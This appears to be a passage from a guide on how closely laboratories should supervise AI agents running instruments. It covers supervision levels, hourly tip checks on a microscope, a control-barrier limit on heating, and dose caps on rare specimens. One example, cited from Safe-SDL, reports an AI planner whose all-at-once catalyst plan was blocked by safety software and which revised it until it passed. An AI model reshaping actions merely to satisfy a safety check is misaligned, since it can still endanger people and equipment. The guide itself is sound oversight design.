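Having somebody on call is enough only if an agent or an alarm can detect the fault, because nobody gets a message until then. Faults can go undetected even when an experiment poses little danger. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, describes Claude-Light, a teaching instrument with a coloured lamp and a light sensor. People have run more than 73,000 experiments on it over the internet, and a bad command wastes a second or two. But daylight and office lights also reach the sensor and saturate some of its channels at certain times of day, so an agent could run safely all night and still collect wrong data.

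| Supervision | Suitable when |
|---|---|
| A person approves every action | The agent is new to the instrument, and most of its actions could do lasting damage |
| A person approves listed actions | Most actions are reversible, and the laboratory can name the few that aren't |
| A person watches | Faults develop slowly enough for a person to stop them, and a person would see things that the sensors miss |
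| A person is on call | Faults reliably trigger an alarm, and the experiment can wait safely |
| A person reviews the work afterwards | The worst outcome is a lost run, an independent check would expose a bad result, and the laboratory can live with the failure rate its tests allow |

A laboratory can combine these, and most should. It can also loosen supervision in stages, as the team at Boston College did when it went from approving each action to watching the agent and then to leaving it alone. *Safe-SDL* recommends returning automatically to closer supervision after an incident, until the laboratory has found the cause and confirmed the fix. A new model version is also a good reason to return to closer supervision.

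### An overnight microscope scan

An atomic force microscope that maps a hard, durable sample for eight hours poses no danger to people. The laboratory can repeat a bad scan, and a blunt tip costs little to replace. Fixed limits on the force and the range of movement protect the instrument.

The weak point is that the microscope has no readout for the condition of its tip. The agent can check the tip by scanning a small grid of known shape at the start of the night and again every hour. If the grid suddenly looks worse, the tip changed in the last hour, and only that hour's images are in doubt. If the agent checked only in the morning, a worse scan would put the whole night's images in doubt.

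After 60 nights without a failure, the failure rate is below about 5%, and a review in the morning is enough. If the agent has run for only a few nights, somebody should stay until the tip has reached the surface and the first images look right. If the agent may also repair the tip with voltage pulses, the laboratory should cap the number of pulses, because each one can ruin a good tip.

### A heated reaction with flammable solvent

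This task is dangerous and irreversible, and some of its faults are hard to detect. A hot plate's display doesn't show how hot the liquid is, and a camera won't show vapour leaking from a joint.

A person should approve the recipe before anything is mixed, and should especially check how fast the reagents will be added. *Safe-SDL* describes a case in which an AI planner proposed adding all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would rise sharply to 300 °C, and the safety software rejected the command. The planner then revised the plan to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepted it.

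Adding a reagent slowly limits heating only if each portion reacts before the next is added. Suppose the complete reaction would heat the mixture by 150 degrees if it happened all at once. If the reagent is added in 30 equal portions, each portion heats the mixture by 5 degrees. But if the flask is too cold for the reaction to start, the portions accumulate unnoticed and may all react together later. The agent should therefore have to measure a temperature rise after the first portion before it can add the second.

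Fixed code can also restrict how fast the temperature climbs. *Safe-SDL* proposes a method called a control barrier function, which in this case comes down to

d*T*/d*t* ≤ *γ* (*T*max − *T*)

where *T* is the temperature of the liquid, *T*max is the limit and *γ* sets how strict the rule is. With a limit of 70 °C and *γ* = 0.1 per minute, the liquid may warm by 2 degrees a minute at 50 °C but only by 0.2 at 68 °C. If the agent asks for more heat, the code applies the nearest setting that obeys the rule. This protects the experiment only while the cooling is stronger than the heat from the reaction. Once a reaction runs away, no permitted setting will bring it back.

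When an agent runs a heated reaction, the laboratory needs protection that doesn't depend on the control software, such as a small batch, a blanket of inert gas and a separate cut-off for the heater. A person should approve the start of heating and stay to watch until the flask has cooled. The stop command must turn off the heat but keep the cooling and stirring running. Once the flask has cooled, the agent can analyse the product on its own. Leaving the reaction itself unattended would be acceptable only if these protections can contain the worst case and the laboratory's safety rules allow it, however many runs the agent has completed without a problem.

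### A sample that cannot be replaced

An experiment can pose no danger to people and still do irreversible damage. For example, every exposure in an electron microscope does some damage to a rare biological specimen. If each of 20 exposures has a 1% chance of destroying the specimen, the chance of losing it during the experiment is about 18%.

Approving exposures in advance helps more here than watching them, because a bad exposure is over before a person can react. The agent doesn't need approval to plan, analyse earlier images or move the stage with the beam off. A person approves each exposure, or each small group of exposures with the same settings, and fixed code tracks the total dose and blocks any exposure that would exceed the limit.

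Before working on a rare specimen, the agent should rehearse the whole procedure on an expendable one of the same kind. This will expose a wrong setting or steps in the wrong order, though the rare specimen may be more delicate than its stand-in. On the rare specimen, the agent should start with the least important area and then wait while a person examines the images. If the specimen can be divided into four, the laboratory should give the agent one quarter at a time, so that an unforeseen mistake ruins only that quarter.
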